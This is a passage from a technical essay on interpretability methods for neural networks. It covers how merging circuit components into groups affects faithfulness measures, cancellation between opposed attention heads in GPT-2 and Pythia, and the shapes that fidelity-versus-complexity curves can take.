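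The wrong-scale error shows why swapping states is a weaker test than setting values. The system computes $m = 2x$ and then $z = m + 3$. The explanation has $m = 3x$ and $z = \tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$. Copying $m$ from the source input $x = 3$ puts 6 into the system and 9 into the explanation, and both give $z = 9$. Setting $m$ to 6 in both gives $z = 9$ in the system and $z = 7$ in the explanation. IIA would likewise miss a supernode summary with the wrong scale if the rest of the diagram compensated for it.

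Two IIA results are puzzling. IIA detected an error involving a state that no input produces, even though swaps between ordinary inputs should never reach such a state. It also missed a real effect that the explanation rules out, which swapping $m$ should have revealed. The implementation may be responsible, so these two rows are weak evidence about IIA in general.

The case for perturbing omitted variables also has a narrower basis than it may appear, because only two of the ten systems have any. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the first two planted errors. CAE also does not rule out contrived groupings, since a sufficiently complicated map from detailed to coarse states can pass.

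About 30 interventions were enough to expose most of the broken explanations, but rare errors take more to find. In a transformer built to rank the tokens in a sequence, one explanation was wrong only when the first token was the smallest. The number of interventions needed to detect this error grew with sequence length, at roughly 2.5 per token. Similarly, a merge that fails on 1% of inputs needs about 300 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

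CAE has a further property that helps with successive merges. If $D$ is the total variation distance between outcome distributions, and the interventions at the different levels match, errors add up at most:

$$\mathrm{CAE}(\text{components}\to\text{coarse})\le \mathrm{CAE}(\text{components}\to\text{fine})+\mathrm{CAE}(\text{fine}\to\text{coarse}).$$

If a fine grouping has an error of 0.03 relative to the network, and merging its groups adds an error of 0.04 relative to the fine grouping, the coarse grouping has an error of at most 0.07 relative to the network. KL divergence does not guarantee such a bound in general.

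### Whole components or single edges

Even with a suitable measure, the way researchers run the test can change the result. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to MLP C but not the edge from A to MLP D. Edge-level evaluation sends A's clean output to C and its corrupted output to D. Source-level evaluation sends the clean output to both, because A is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

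Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges shared by circuits from all five of their input conditions, which differed in how common the tokens were in the training data. In the largest model, keeping only these shared edges gave an accuracy of about 0.12. Keeping every outgoing edge of the same components raised it to about 0.97, an increase of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 in the smallest model. Complete circuits have less room to improve. In the largest model, they already averaged 0.88 with only their own edges.

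Merging can inflate fidelity in the same way. Suppose an edge between two supernodes stands for a hundred possible connections, of which the original circuit included only 15. If the test of the merged diagram switches on all hundred, it restores 85 connections that the circuit left out, so fidelity could rise even though merging lost information. A fair comparison uses the same 15 connections before and after the merge.

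A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on the values that researchers substitute for everything outside it. With values from corrupted inputs, the circuits had average accuracies of 0.42 to 0.96, depending on the model. With average activations, the range was 0.14 to 0.68, and with zeros, accuracy fell to near chance for the larger models.

### One replacement at a time or all together

A replaced part passes its errors on to later parts. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this effect by replacing all four MLPs of their small language model with transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output. In a clean-input test, each transcoder receives the residual stream as the original model computes it. In an error-propagating test, it receives a stream that already contains the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the increase over the model's original loss of 2.71.

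| Replacement | Clean-input test | Error-propagating test |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | About 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with propagating errors | About 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Pieces of the original weight matrices | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders did well only in the test that matched their training. Those trained with propagating errors had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, so they could score well even if some did not imitate their own MLPs. The weight pieces were stable because they are parts of the original computation, although the best transcoders beat them in a matched test.

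Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders one layer at a time. Replacing a single MLP with one of these raised the loss by 0.13–0.19, and replacing all four raised it by 0.56–0.99, somewhat more than four times as much. A test that summarizes one supernode and leaves the others intact may therefore make a diagram look more faithful than it is when every supernode is reduced to one number.

### Rebuilding members from the group summary

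For a measure to react to merging, the merged description has to affect the run. One way to ensure this is to throw away the members' own activations, rebuild them from the group summary, and let the network continue from the rebuilt values. If the members have activations $x_i$ and the summary is $s=\sum_i v_i x_i$, a simple rule is

$$\hat x_i = r_i s,\qquad r_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x_i s]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]},$$

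where the averages come from a separate set of prompts. This choice of $r_i$ minimizes the average squared error in each member. For transcoder features with decoder vectors $d_i$, the researcher adds $\sum_i(\hat x_i-x_i)d_i$ to the MLP's output, which leaves the transcoder's own error unchanged.

The test has three parts:

1. On ordinary prompts, run the network once normally and once with the rebuilt members, and compare the outputs by KL divergence.
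2. For a whole-group intervention, copy the members' states from a second prompt. Run the network once with the copied states and once with states rebuilt from their summary.
3. For a single-member intervention, change one member and run the network. Then compute the new summary, rebuild every member from it, and run the network again.

In the example of A and B, C receives 2 units of input per unit of A and half a unit per unit of B. Suppose A is three times as active as B on nearly all prompts, and the summary is their total. The rule then assigns three quarters of the total to A and one quarter to B.

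| Test | A, B | Rebuilt A, B | C's input | C's input after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Both members doubled | 6, 2 | 6, 2 | 13 | 13 |
| States copied from an unusual prompt | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| A alone set to 0 | 0, 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.625 |

Doubling both members reveals nothing because it preserves their ratio. Copying states reveals a problem only if some prompt has an unusual mix of members. Changing A alone can reveal a problem even if no such prompt exists. It also covers cases that Bushnaq and colleagues describe, in which removing two parts together leaves the output unchanged but removing either one alone changes it.

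The three results should stay separate. A diagram meant only to predict the effect of changing a whole supernode can still be useful if it fails the third part, but readers should not use it to predict the effect of editing one feature.

Rebuilding can create states that the network never produces, such as weak activations in features that would normally be silent. To check for this, researchers can swap members' states between two real prompts with the same summary, as suggested earlier. They should also perturb the ungrouped components in a separate run, since rebuilding the groups cannot reveal a path outside them.

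When every group has one member, rebuilding changes nothing, so the error is zero regardless of the circuit's own faithfulness score. Any error with larger groups therefore comes from the summaries. To measure how much error a particular merge adds, the researcher runs the test on the groupings before and after the merge, keeping the components, connections, prompts and interventions the same. Each test rebuilds one group at a time, then all the groups together.

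## Groups whose members push in opposite directions

Merging two components with opposite effects can produce a group that appears to do nothing. Suppose a reader has weights of 3 and −3 on the two members. The mean weight is zero, so the merged description predicts zero input whatever the activations are. With activations of 2 and 1, the reader receives 3 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 3. The earlier error formula also gives 3 × 0.5 + (−3) × (−0.5) = 3, so the merged description misses the entire input.

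### Cancelling on every input or only on average

If the two members always have equal activations, their effects cancel and the reader receives zero, as the merged description predicts. No test on ordinary prompts will find an error. The description fails once someone changes only one member. With both activations at 2, setting the second to zero raises the reader's input from 0 to 6, but the merged description still predicts 0.

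Now suppose the activations are (2, 1) on half the prompts and (1, 2) on the other half. The reader receives 3 on the first half and −3 on the second. The average is zero, so the merged description gets the mean right, but it is wrong by 3 on every prompt.

As before, the weighted sum $3(x_1 - x_2)$ would give this reader's input exactly in both cases, but a reader with weights of 3 and 3 would need a different summary. Recording the signs would take only one extra bit per member.

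When effects nearly cancel, a small error in one of them can also be large relative to their total. For example, effects of +30 and −29 add up to 1. If a description underestimates the first by 5%, the total becomes −0.5, which has the wrong sign.

### The cancellation ratio

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, defined a measure of cancellation for a single component across many prompts. Their paper is about attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate what activation patching would find for every component at once. If $I(n; x)$ is the effect of patching component $n$ on prompt pair $x$, the cancellation ratio is

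$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_x I(n;x)\right|}{\sum_x \left|I(n;x)\right|}.$$

This measure of cancellation is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they add up to zero. Kramár and colleagues plotted it for models of several sizes on sentences in which the model must name the person who receives something. They describe cancellation as frequent, so they take absolute values before averaging over prompts. They draw no conclusion about whether cancellation grows with model size, and they did not measure how many important components an average of signed effects would miss.

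The formula can also be applied to the members of a group on one prompt, although Kramár and colleagues did not use it that way. If member $i$ has effect $e_i$, the ratio becomes

$$R = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i e_i\right|}{\sum_i |e_i|} = \frac{2\min(P, N)}{P + N},$$

where $P$ is the sum of the positive effects and $N$ is the size of the sum of the negative ones. For effects of +3, −3 and +1, the total is 1 and the absolute values add up to 7, so the ratio is 1 − 1/7 = 0.86. The second form gives the same result, with $P = 4$ and $N = 3$. It also makes the number easier to interpret, because half the ratio is the share of the absolute effects that has the less common sign, here 3/7.

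The two versions detect different problems, as the example with weights of 3 and −3 shows.

| Activations on two prompts | Reader's input | Ratio across members | Ratio of the group's total across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) and (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 1 on both | Undefined (0/0) |
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3 and −3 | 0.67 on both | 1 |

In the first row, the members cancel on every input, and only the ratio across members is informative. In the second row, that ratio is lower, but the merged description makes larger errors on ordinary prompts. Neither version of the ratio depends on the overall size of the effects. Effects of +0.003 and −0.003 give the same ratio as +3 and −3, so the ratio should be reported with the sum of absolute effects.

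### Negative heads in GPT-2

The best-known case of opposed components comes from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues traced how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Others, called negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. A method that groups heads by what they attend to would probably put both kinds in the same group.

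A later paper, *Copy Suppression* (2023), by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, found a reason for the opposition. It reports that the negative heads respond to names that earlier components already predict. When the model is about to repeat a word from the context too confidently, these heads reduce that word's logit, which makes the model's probabilities more accurate overall.

One experiment shows that the negative heads depend closely on the name movers. The researchers replaced the part of the negative heads' input that comes from the name movers with its value on sentences containing three different names. The negative heads' attention to the correct name, "Mary", then exceeded their attention to the first "John" by only 0.08 in one head and 0.0006 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

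This dependence produces self-repair, in which the rest of the network partly makes up for a removed component. Removing the name movers leaves the negative heads less to suppress, so the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrinks less than expected. As a simplified example, suppose the name movers add 4 to this lead, the negative heads take away half of whatever the name movers add, and nothing else affects it.

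| Heads removed | Lead of "Mary" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | – |
| Name movers | 0 | −2 |
| Negative heads | 4 | +2 |
| Both | 0 | −2 |

The separate changes add up to zero, which gives a cancellation ratio of 1, as if the whole group had no effect. But removing both kinds of head together lowers performance by 2. Using this joint effect in the numerator, instead of the sum of the separate effects, lowers the ratio to 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. When self-repair is likely, researchers should remove the whole group together as well as removing each part separately.

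Opposed heads in other models may not work the same way. *Copy Suppression* mentions a head in another version of GPT-2 small that also pushed less strongly against the correct name after earlier name movers were removed. But on ordinary sentences it attended equally to both names, unlike the negative heads in the original model.

### A larger set of opposed heads

In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) measured opposition within a whole set of heads. The prompts contain four pairs of digits, each labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and the model must label a fifth pair. The "hierarchical" rules include simple comparisons, such as labelling a pair A if its digits add up to more than 7. The "modular" rules depend on whether the sum is divisible by a given number.

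Wang first selected heads whose output depends on the example labels, then intervened on each head to test whether it supports the correct label (a "writer") or works against it (a "canceller"). Wang then set the two groups' outputs to zero on 500 new prompts, first separately and then together. The table shows the average change in the correct label's log-probability lead, in nats (natural-log units). The last column is the cancellation ratio with the joint effect in the numerator.

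| Rules and Pythia model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.248 | +0.288 | +0.002 | 1.00 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.558 | +0.160 | −0.430 | 0.40 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.321 | +0.150 | −0.128 | 0.73 |
| Modular, 410M | −0.391 | +0.165 | −0.144 | 0.74 |
| Modular, 1B | −0.993 | +0.206 | −0.784 | 0.35 |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.486 | +0.130 | −0.375 | 0.39 |

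In the first row, removing only the six cancellers raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%. But the eight writers and six cancellers together have almost no effect on average, so a researcher who tested all 14 heads as one group would wrongly conclude that they don't matter.

In the fourth row, removing both groups lowered the average lead by 0.144 nats but raised accuracy from 55.6% to 64.0%. The correct label must have gained on many prompts and lost more heavily on others, which the average alone does not show.

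The near-perfect cancellation in the first row depends on the type of ablation. When Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their averages instead of zero, the joint change was −0.172 and the ratio fell to 0.73. With zeros, the sum of the separate effects was within 0.09 nats of the joint effect in all six settings, but with averages the gap reached 0.17. The models were also only 55–61% accurate on a task where guessing gives 50%. Models that have learned the task well may have less opposition, or may organize it differently.

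Pruning heads before merging them can hide this opposition. Wang ranked heads by the absolute size of their effect under ablation and kept the top 20 in each setting. On the hierarchical rules, these lists contained 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the modular rules, they contained 16 of the 27 writers but only 1 of the 13 cancellers. A group built from either kind of list would show little cancellation, because pruning removed most of the heads on one side.

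### Opposite effects within one component

Cancellation can occur before anyone groups components. Most automatic methods for finding circuits give each connection a single score for all token positions, which is already a kind of merging. If a connection contributes +100 at one position and −98 at another, its summed score is 2, and the method may discard it as unimportant.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured how often this changes the selection. They scored each connection in GPT-2 small at every position on the same naming task. They then ranked the connections once by the sum of their absolute scores across positions and once by the absolute value of the sum of their signed scores, which lets opposite scores cancel. As a control, they compared rankings made by the same method on different subsets of the data.

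| Connections kept | Difference between the two rankings | Difference in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% |

About one in six of the top 1% of connections therefore depends on when the signs are dropped, several times more than sampling noise would explain. Taking absolute values everywhere creates another problem, because many small scores can together outrank one large one. When Haklay and colleagues compared the sum of absolute scores with the largest score at any position, the top 1% differed by 17.5%, against 3.6% in the control.

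Haklay and colleagues' solution is to score each position separately or, for sentences of different lengths, each labelled span of text. On a task about completing years, the resulting circuits had far fewer connections than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. This is an improvement in pruning, since the scores only determine which connections to keep. The method still adds signed scores within a span and averages them across examples, so some cancellation can remain.

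Bayat Makou and colleagues found less cancellation on their copying task. Adding signed scores over positions kept 87–93% of the total absolute score. The other 7–13% cancelled, and half of that, about 3.5–6.5% of the total, came from scores with the less common sign. The task leaves little room for cancellation, because 64–74% of the attribution is at the position where the model makes its prediction. Haklay and colleagues instead counted connections that drop out of a ranking, so the two results may be compatible.

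The order of operations matters for the same reason in *DifFRACT*, which traces circuits in image generators. Starting from a target feature, it repeatedly looks for earlier features that contribute to it, keeping positions separate as it searches. If it merged positions first, a feature whose contributions cancelled across positions would never enter the graph. Merging afterwards can still make that feature's connection look weak, and a later pruning step could then remove it. The stored activation maps show where a feature was active, but not where it helped or worked against the target. The paper reports that cancellation did not seem to be the main limitation for the targets it studied, but it doesn't give a cancellation ratio.

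Effects can also cancel between paths from the same component. A component affects the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. An estimate of −9.9 for the indirect effect is 10% off, but it gives a total of 0.1, which is ten times too small. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputing the estimates, and averaging their absolute values. In one experiment, they highlighted three neurons that had ranked very low without this change. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. Neurons like these don't have a single sign, so placing them in a "positive" or "negative" group would misrepresent one of their paths.

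### How often clustering mixes signs

Components with similar triggers often have opposite effects. Arora and colleagues observed this among the neurons they grouped with *ADAG* and wanted to keep such neurons apart, because mixed groups respond only weakly to steering. They compared clustering methods on the state-capitals questions by counting opposed pairs, meaning two neurons in the same group whose contributions have opposite signs for every candidate token. The table also gives the standard deviation of group size divided by the mean, which measures how unequal the groups are in size.

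| Method | Opposed pairs, 16 groups | Opposed pairs, 64 groups | Size inequality, 16 and 64 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ADAG* | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.34 and 0.39 |
| *ADAG* without normalization | 1.3% | 11.7% | 1.91 and 3.05 |
| K-means | 14.4% | 10.3% | 2.97 and 4.16 |
| Ward clustering | 14.6% | 12.4% | 3.28 and 5.18 |
| Ordinary spectral clustering | 20.2% | 22.5% | 3.81 and 7.12 |

K-means, which puts each neuron in the group with the nearest centre, leaves far more opposed pairs than *ADAG*. The similarity score explains only part of the difference. The second row uses the same score, but its spectral clustering does not adjust for how strongly each neuron is linked to the others. With 64 groups, this method leaves more opposed pairs than k-means.

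The methods with many opposed pairs also produce very unequal groups, and large groups account for most of the pairs counted. A group of 100 neurons contains 4,950 pairs, while ten groups of ten contain 450 in total. Some of *ADAG*'s advantage may therefore come from avoiding one enormous group. The comparison has no row for randomly formed groups of the same sizes, which would help separate the effect of group size from the effect of how each method chooses which neurons to group.

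A rate of 0.0% also does not mean that every group has a consistent sign. Two neurons with opposite effects on four of the five candidate tokens don't count as opposed, because they agree on the fifth. *ADAG*'s score can also miss opposition that occurs on only some prompts. Suppose two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 on every prompt, but their output similarity is 0.9 on half of the prompts and −0.9 on the rest. They score 0.9 on the first half and zero on the second, so their average is 0.45. That may be high enough to group them together despite their opposition on half of the prompts.

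### Whether to split a group by sign

For a single reader, dividing each mixed group into a positive and a negative one removes the cancellation and at most doubles the number of groups. The number of possible connections grows faster, from 15 pairs for six groups to 66 for twelve. With several readers, two members can have the same sign for one reader and opposite signs for another. Five readers allow 32 patterns of signs, so requiring members to match in sign for every reader could split a group almost back into single components. Splitting by sign also doesn't remove the error caused by unequal weights of the same sign.

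The right split can also change with the input. In the smallest model, six heads acted as cancellers on the hierarchical rules. When Wang removed them on prompts asking for antonyms, the logit of the correct answer fell by 1.56, so the group was supporting the correct answer there. On questions about capitals, the group still worked against it. All the groups kept their signs across the two families of labelling rules. A split that works for one task may therefore hold for close variants and fail on a different kind of question. Some of the reversal on antonyms may come from the measurement, because Wang switched from measuring the correct label's lead over a wrong one to measuring the correct answer's logit alone.

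In other cases, the opposition is the group's function. In the simplified GPT-2 example, the negative heads always remove half of what the name movers add. A single box that outputs half the name movers' contribution would make correct predictions on every ordinary prompt, and also when someone changes the input to the name movers. Splitting it adds a second box and a connection between the two. The longer description is worthwhile for predicting the effect of removing the negative heads, or for explaining why the model is less confident in "Mary" than it would be with the name movers alone.

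A compromise is to draw the group as one box but store two numbers for it, the total positive effect and the total negative effect on a chosen output. For effects of +3, −3 and +1, these are 4 and −3. The diagram stays as easy to read, and readers can check whether a net effect of 1 comes from one weak effect or from strong effects that mostly cancel. The box should still count as two variables when calculating description length, and the signs of the effects still need checking on each new task.

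## Whether fidelity falls gradually or at a threshold

Merging two components that do nearly the same job barely reduces fidelity, but merging two that have opposing effects can reduce it a lot in one step. Simplifying a whole circuit may take hundreds of merges of both kinds. Fidelity might decline a little with each merge, or hold steady until one of them removes a distinction the network depends on.

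### Tracing a fidelity curve

A fidelity curve plots fidelity against the number of groups or the description length. A researcher could trace one as follows:

1. Fix the components, connections, prompts and interventions. Keep them the same at every level, including interventions on single members.
2. Divide the prompts into two sets, one for choosing merges and fitting group summaries, the other for measuring fidelity.
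3. Start with each component in its own group and merge two groups at a time, so that every coarser grouping is made of whole groups from the finer one.
4. At each level, run the network with the members rebuilt from their group summaries, as described earlier.
5. Compare the outputs with those of the intact network, and store the result for each prompt as well as the average.
6. Repeat with different random seeds and different divisions of the prompts.
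7. Repeat with random groupings of the same sizes.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses a control like the one in step 7, but groups examples instead of components. It finds a circuit for each group and compares the results with circuits from random groups that match in number and size. For a series of merges, a researcher can shuffle the components once and then apply the same sequence of merges to the shuffled list, so that the random groups are nested and have the right sizes at every level. Shuffling only within layers is fairer, because groups that mix distant layers may do badly whatever the merging method.

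Reducing 458 components to one group takes 457 merges. Measuring fidelity only when the number of groups halves, then adding measurements where fidelity changes sharply, would take much less computation than measuring after every merge. A binary search would be even faster. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of language models trained on proteins, uses one to find the share of neurons that keeps a circuit's faithfulness score at about 0.8. But a binary search finds only one point on the fidelity curve, and it assumes that fidelity never rises as merging continues.

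Nested merges have a drawback too, because a bad early merge affects every later level. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, removed neurons from image classifiers and used the remaining neurons to replace them. Removing too many neurons and then restoring some gave better accuracy than removing only enough to reach the same size. A steep fall on a nested curve may therefore reflect the order of the merges. Regrouping the components from scratch at that size would help check this.

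### The first loss and the collapse

Two points on the curve are easy to confuse: the merge at which loss first becomes positive, and the merge at which the description stops being useful. A formula from Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, helps to separate them. It gives the extra prediction loss when a language model no longer distinguishes certain states of the world. The same algebra applies to a circuit if $w$ is the joint state of the grouped components, $c$ is the state of the rest of the network, and interventions set the two independently:

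$$\text{extra loss} = \mathbb{E}_c\Big[\sum_x \pi_x\,\mathrm{JS}\big(\{P_w(\cdot\mid c)\}_{w\in C_x}\big)\Big].$$

Here $C_x$ is the set of states that share the summary values $x$, $\pi_x$ is how often those values occur, and $P_w(\cdot\mid c)$ is the model's output distribution. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence from each distribution in a set to their weighted mixture. The loss is zero only if all states with the same summary have the same effect on the output. The formula gives the smallest loss that any description based on the summaries can achieve, but a particular rule for rebuilding the members may have a higher loss.

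Suppose two equally common states share a summary. In the first, the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.6 and "Dallas" 0.4. In the second, it gives each 0.5. Merging these states loses 0.007 bits. If the probabilities of "Austin" are instead 0.95 and 0.05, merging loses 0.71 bits. The first merge in a circuit probably causes some loss, but it may be far too small to matter.

If the second pair of states occurs in only 1% of cases, it also contributes 0.007 bits to the average loss. The same average can therefore result from a small loss on every input or a large loss on a few.

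When each coarser summary can be computed from the finer ones, as when smaller totals are added to make larger ones, further merging never lowers this minimum loss. If measured fidelity improves after a merge, the cause must be the rebuilding rule, the fidelity measure or noise.

The order of merging also affects the shape of the curve. An algorithm that always picks the merge that loses the least fidelity will leave the most damaging merges until last, so the curve tends to start flat and get steeper even if the circuit has no natural number of groups.

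### Rate–distortion curves

Claude Shannon's rate–distortion theory studies the smallest number of bits (the rate) that a description must carry about the original data for each allowed average error (the distortion). *How many clusters?* applies it to clustering, where naming one of $N$ clusters takes at most $\log_2 N$ bits, usually far fewer than a full description of the data point. Gauderis and colleagues treat explanation as such a problem, with complexity as the rate and lost faithfulness as the distortion.

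Suppose four components affect a reader with weights 1, 2, 11 and 12, and we merge them into groups by replacing each weight with its group's average. The table lists the average number of bits needed to identify a randomly chosen component's group.

| Grouping of the weights | Bits | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 11 and 12 separate | 2 | 0 |
| 1 with 2, but 11 and 12 separate | 1.5 | 0.5 |
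| 1 with 2, and 11 with 12 | 1 | 1 |
| All together | 0 | 101 |

The first two merges each add 0.5 to the error and the third adds 100, so among actual groupings, almost all of the increase comes in one step.

Rate–distortion theory also allows randomized descriptions, which remove the step. Using the two-group description half the time and the single group the other half takes 0.5 bits on average and has an average error of 51. Other proportions give the other points on the straight line between these two descriptions. The best possible curve can't lie above any such line, so it is convex and has no jumps. However, a diagram that a person reads uses one grouping rather than a random mixture, so a convex curve does not guarantee that fidelity declines gradually in practice.

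The best number of groups can still change suddenly along a convex curve. Suppose we choose the number of groups that minimizes squared error plus $\lambda$ times the number of bits. One group is best when $\lambda$ is above 100, two groups are best when it is between 1 and 100, and four are best when it is below 1. Three groups tie for best at $\lambda = 1$ but are never the only best choice. Deterministic annealing, a clustering method, uses critical values of this kind. It starts with everything in one cluster and gradually increases the weight on error, and clusters split each time the weight passes a critical value.

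### Phase transitions in the information bottleneck

The information bottleneck replaces squared error with information about something relevant. *The information bottleneck method*, which introduced the idea, compresses a variable $X$ into $Z$ while keeping information about a second variable $Y$. It does this by minimizing

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable carries about another. For a circuit, $X$ could be the state of all the components, $Z$ the group summaries and $Y$ the model's output. A larger $\beta$ puts more value on predicting the output.

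As $\beta$ rises, clusters in the best solution split at critical values of $\beta$. According to the original paper, these splits are second-order phase transitions, so the new clusters start out identical and gradually move apart. The information about $Y$ therefore changes gradually at each split, even though the number of clusters jumps.

When $X$ and $Y$ are Gaussian, the critical values have a simple form, which *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) quotes from earlier work:

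$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{1-\lambda_i}.$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the share of the variance in one direction of $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. If the shares are 0.5 and 0.9, the critical values are 2 and 10. The best summary keeps nothing below 2, one number between 2 and 10, and two numbers above 10.

The deterministic version of the bottleneck assigns each state to exactly one cluster, which is closer to grouping components in a diagram, and replaces $I(X;Z)$ with the entropy of $Z$. *Pareto-optimal data compression for binary classification tasks* (2019) shows that in this version the best solution jumps from one number of clusters to the next as the trade-off parameter changes, and the information jumps with it. There are solutions in between, but no value of the parameter makes them the best. A researcher who sets the number of groups directly would find them, so these jumps need not appear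 on a fidelity curve.

A small example in *Stable and Convexified Information Bottleneck Optimization via Symbolic Continuation and Entropy-Regularized Trajectories* (2025) shows why the choice of horizontal axis matters. The data have eight states in two broad clusters, each containing two finer ones. With the ordinary bottleneck, the solution jumps from one cluster to two near $\beta = 2.5$ and from two to four near $\beta = 5$. If the solutions before and after a jump are both optimal at that $\beta$, the line between them on a plot of $I(Z;Y)$ against $I(X;Z)$ has a slope of $1/\beta$. Each extra bit of description then adds 0.4 bits about the output at the first jump and 0.2 bits at the second. The paper describes the jumps as vertical segments on this plot, but by this calculation the threshold is in $\beta$, and the optimal trade-off between description length and information about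 the output has no vertical drop.

These results are more useful for understanding what shapes the fidelity curve could take than for measuring a trained network. Nikolaou (2026) notes in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* that the bottleneck's quantities are degenerate for deterministic models, and a network with fixed weights computes its internal states deterministically.

### Which shapes are possible in principle

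A result from algorithmic information theory rules out any general proof that the best achievable fit must improve gradually. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A model of $x$ is a finite set $S$ of strings that includes $x$. As in the two-part code for minimum description length, one part of the description states the set and the other picks out $x$ from it. The structure function

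$$h_x(\alpha) = \min_S\{\log_2|S| : x \in S,\ K(S)\le\alpha\}$$

gives the number of bits still needed to pick out $x$ when the model can have at most $\alpha$ bits.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, proved that the total length $h_x(\alpha) + \alpha$ can follow essentially any non-increasing path that starts no higher than the string's length and ends at $K(x)$, up to small terms that are typically logarithmic in the string's length. For example, some million-bit strings with a complexity of about 500,000 bits have a total that stays near a million until the model reaches 300,000 bits, then drops to 500,000. At that model size, the number of additional bits needed to pick out the string falls from 700,000 to 200,000.

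A tiny increase in a predictor's complexity can also remove most of its loss. Vereshchagin and Vitányi consider the best program of at most $\alpha$ bits for predicting each bit of $x$ from the bits before it. Its total loss, as a function of $\alpha$, follows nearly the same curve as $h_x$.

Given the theorem, a sharp threshold for circuits can't be ruled out on general grounds. But the theorem shows only that some string exists for each shape of the curve, so thresholds may still be rare. Its models are arbitrary computable sets, whereas a merged circuit has to be built from groups of given components. Vereshchagin and Vitányi warn that their results can't be transferred directly to the model classes statisticians normally use. Nobody can compute the curve exactly either, and the small terms the theorem ignores could be longer than the whole description of a seven-box diagram.

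*Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, a later paper by the same two authors, gives an example in which the error is the share of wrong bits. For some strings, the smallest achievable error drops from 1/3 to 1/6 when the description reaches about 8% of the string's length. Averaging over many strings partly removes such differences and brings the curve close to Shannon's.

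The paper also describes an experiment in which the researchers added noise to a picture of a cross and used an ordinary compression algorithm in place of Kolmogorov complexity. Reproducing the noisy picture exactly took about 3,100 bits. At about 250 bits, where the error curve bent sharply, the best description matched the original cross except for three pixels. Bits beyond that mostly described noise. A circuit whose members differ only in minor ways might have a similar curve, with a long, gentle stretch that becomes steep once merging starts to combine different functions.

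### How losses from successive merges add up

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, compare causal models at different levels of detail using the Jensen–Shannon distance. Like the causal abstraction error, their measures obey a triangle inequality. If $E_m$ is the total error after $m$ merges, and $e_i$ is the error of the $i$th grouping as a description of the one before it, then

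$$E_m \le e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_m \quad\text{and}\quad E_i - E_{i-1} \le e_i.$$

If nineteen merges have an error of at most 0.01 each and one has an error of 0.5, the total is at most 0.69. By the second inequality, the total can rise by 0.5 in one step only if that merge has an error of at least 0.5, so a series of small errors can't make the total jump. This holds only if the error is a true distance and the interventions match at every level. An accuracy score can still drop suddenly after a small change in the outputs.

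The total error can also fall as merging proceeds. Interventional consistency, one measure that Zennaro and colleagues study, translates the detailed model's outcome into the coarse model's terms and compares it with the coarse model's outcome. In one example, a two-variable model of smoking and health has an error of 0.385 relative to a more detailed model. A single-variable model has an error of zero because it contains no causal relationships to test. On this measure, a series of merges that continues down to one variable therefore starts and ends with zero error, regardless of the error in between.

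Their measure of information loss avoids this problem by translating the coarse model's prediction back into detailed outcomes and comparing the two models at that level. The loss is always at least as large as the consistency error. Rebuilding members from group summaries has the same advantage, because a single box must then reproduce the whole circuit's behaviour.

Errors can also grow as they pass through layers. Chau and colleagues prove that after replacing neurons in a network with $L$ layers, the output changes by at most

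$$b\,\frac{1-a^{L-1}}{1-a},\qquad a=\lambda(\lVert W\rVert+\eta),\quad b=\lambda\lVert W\rVert\,\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest mismatch between a removed neuron and its replacement, $\lVert W\rVert$ is the size of the largest weight matrix, and $\lambda$ is the maximum slope of the activation function. $\eta$ limits how much weight the replacements add to the remaining neurons.

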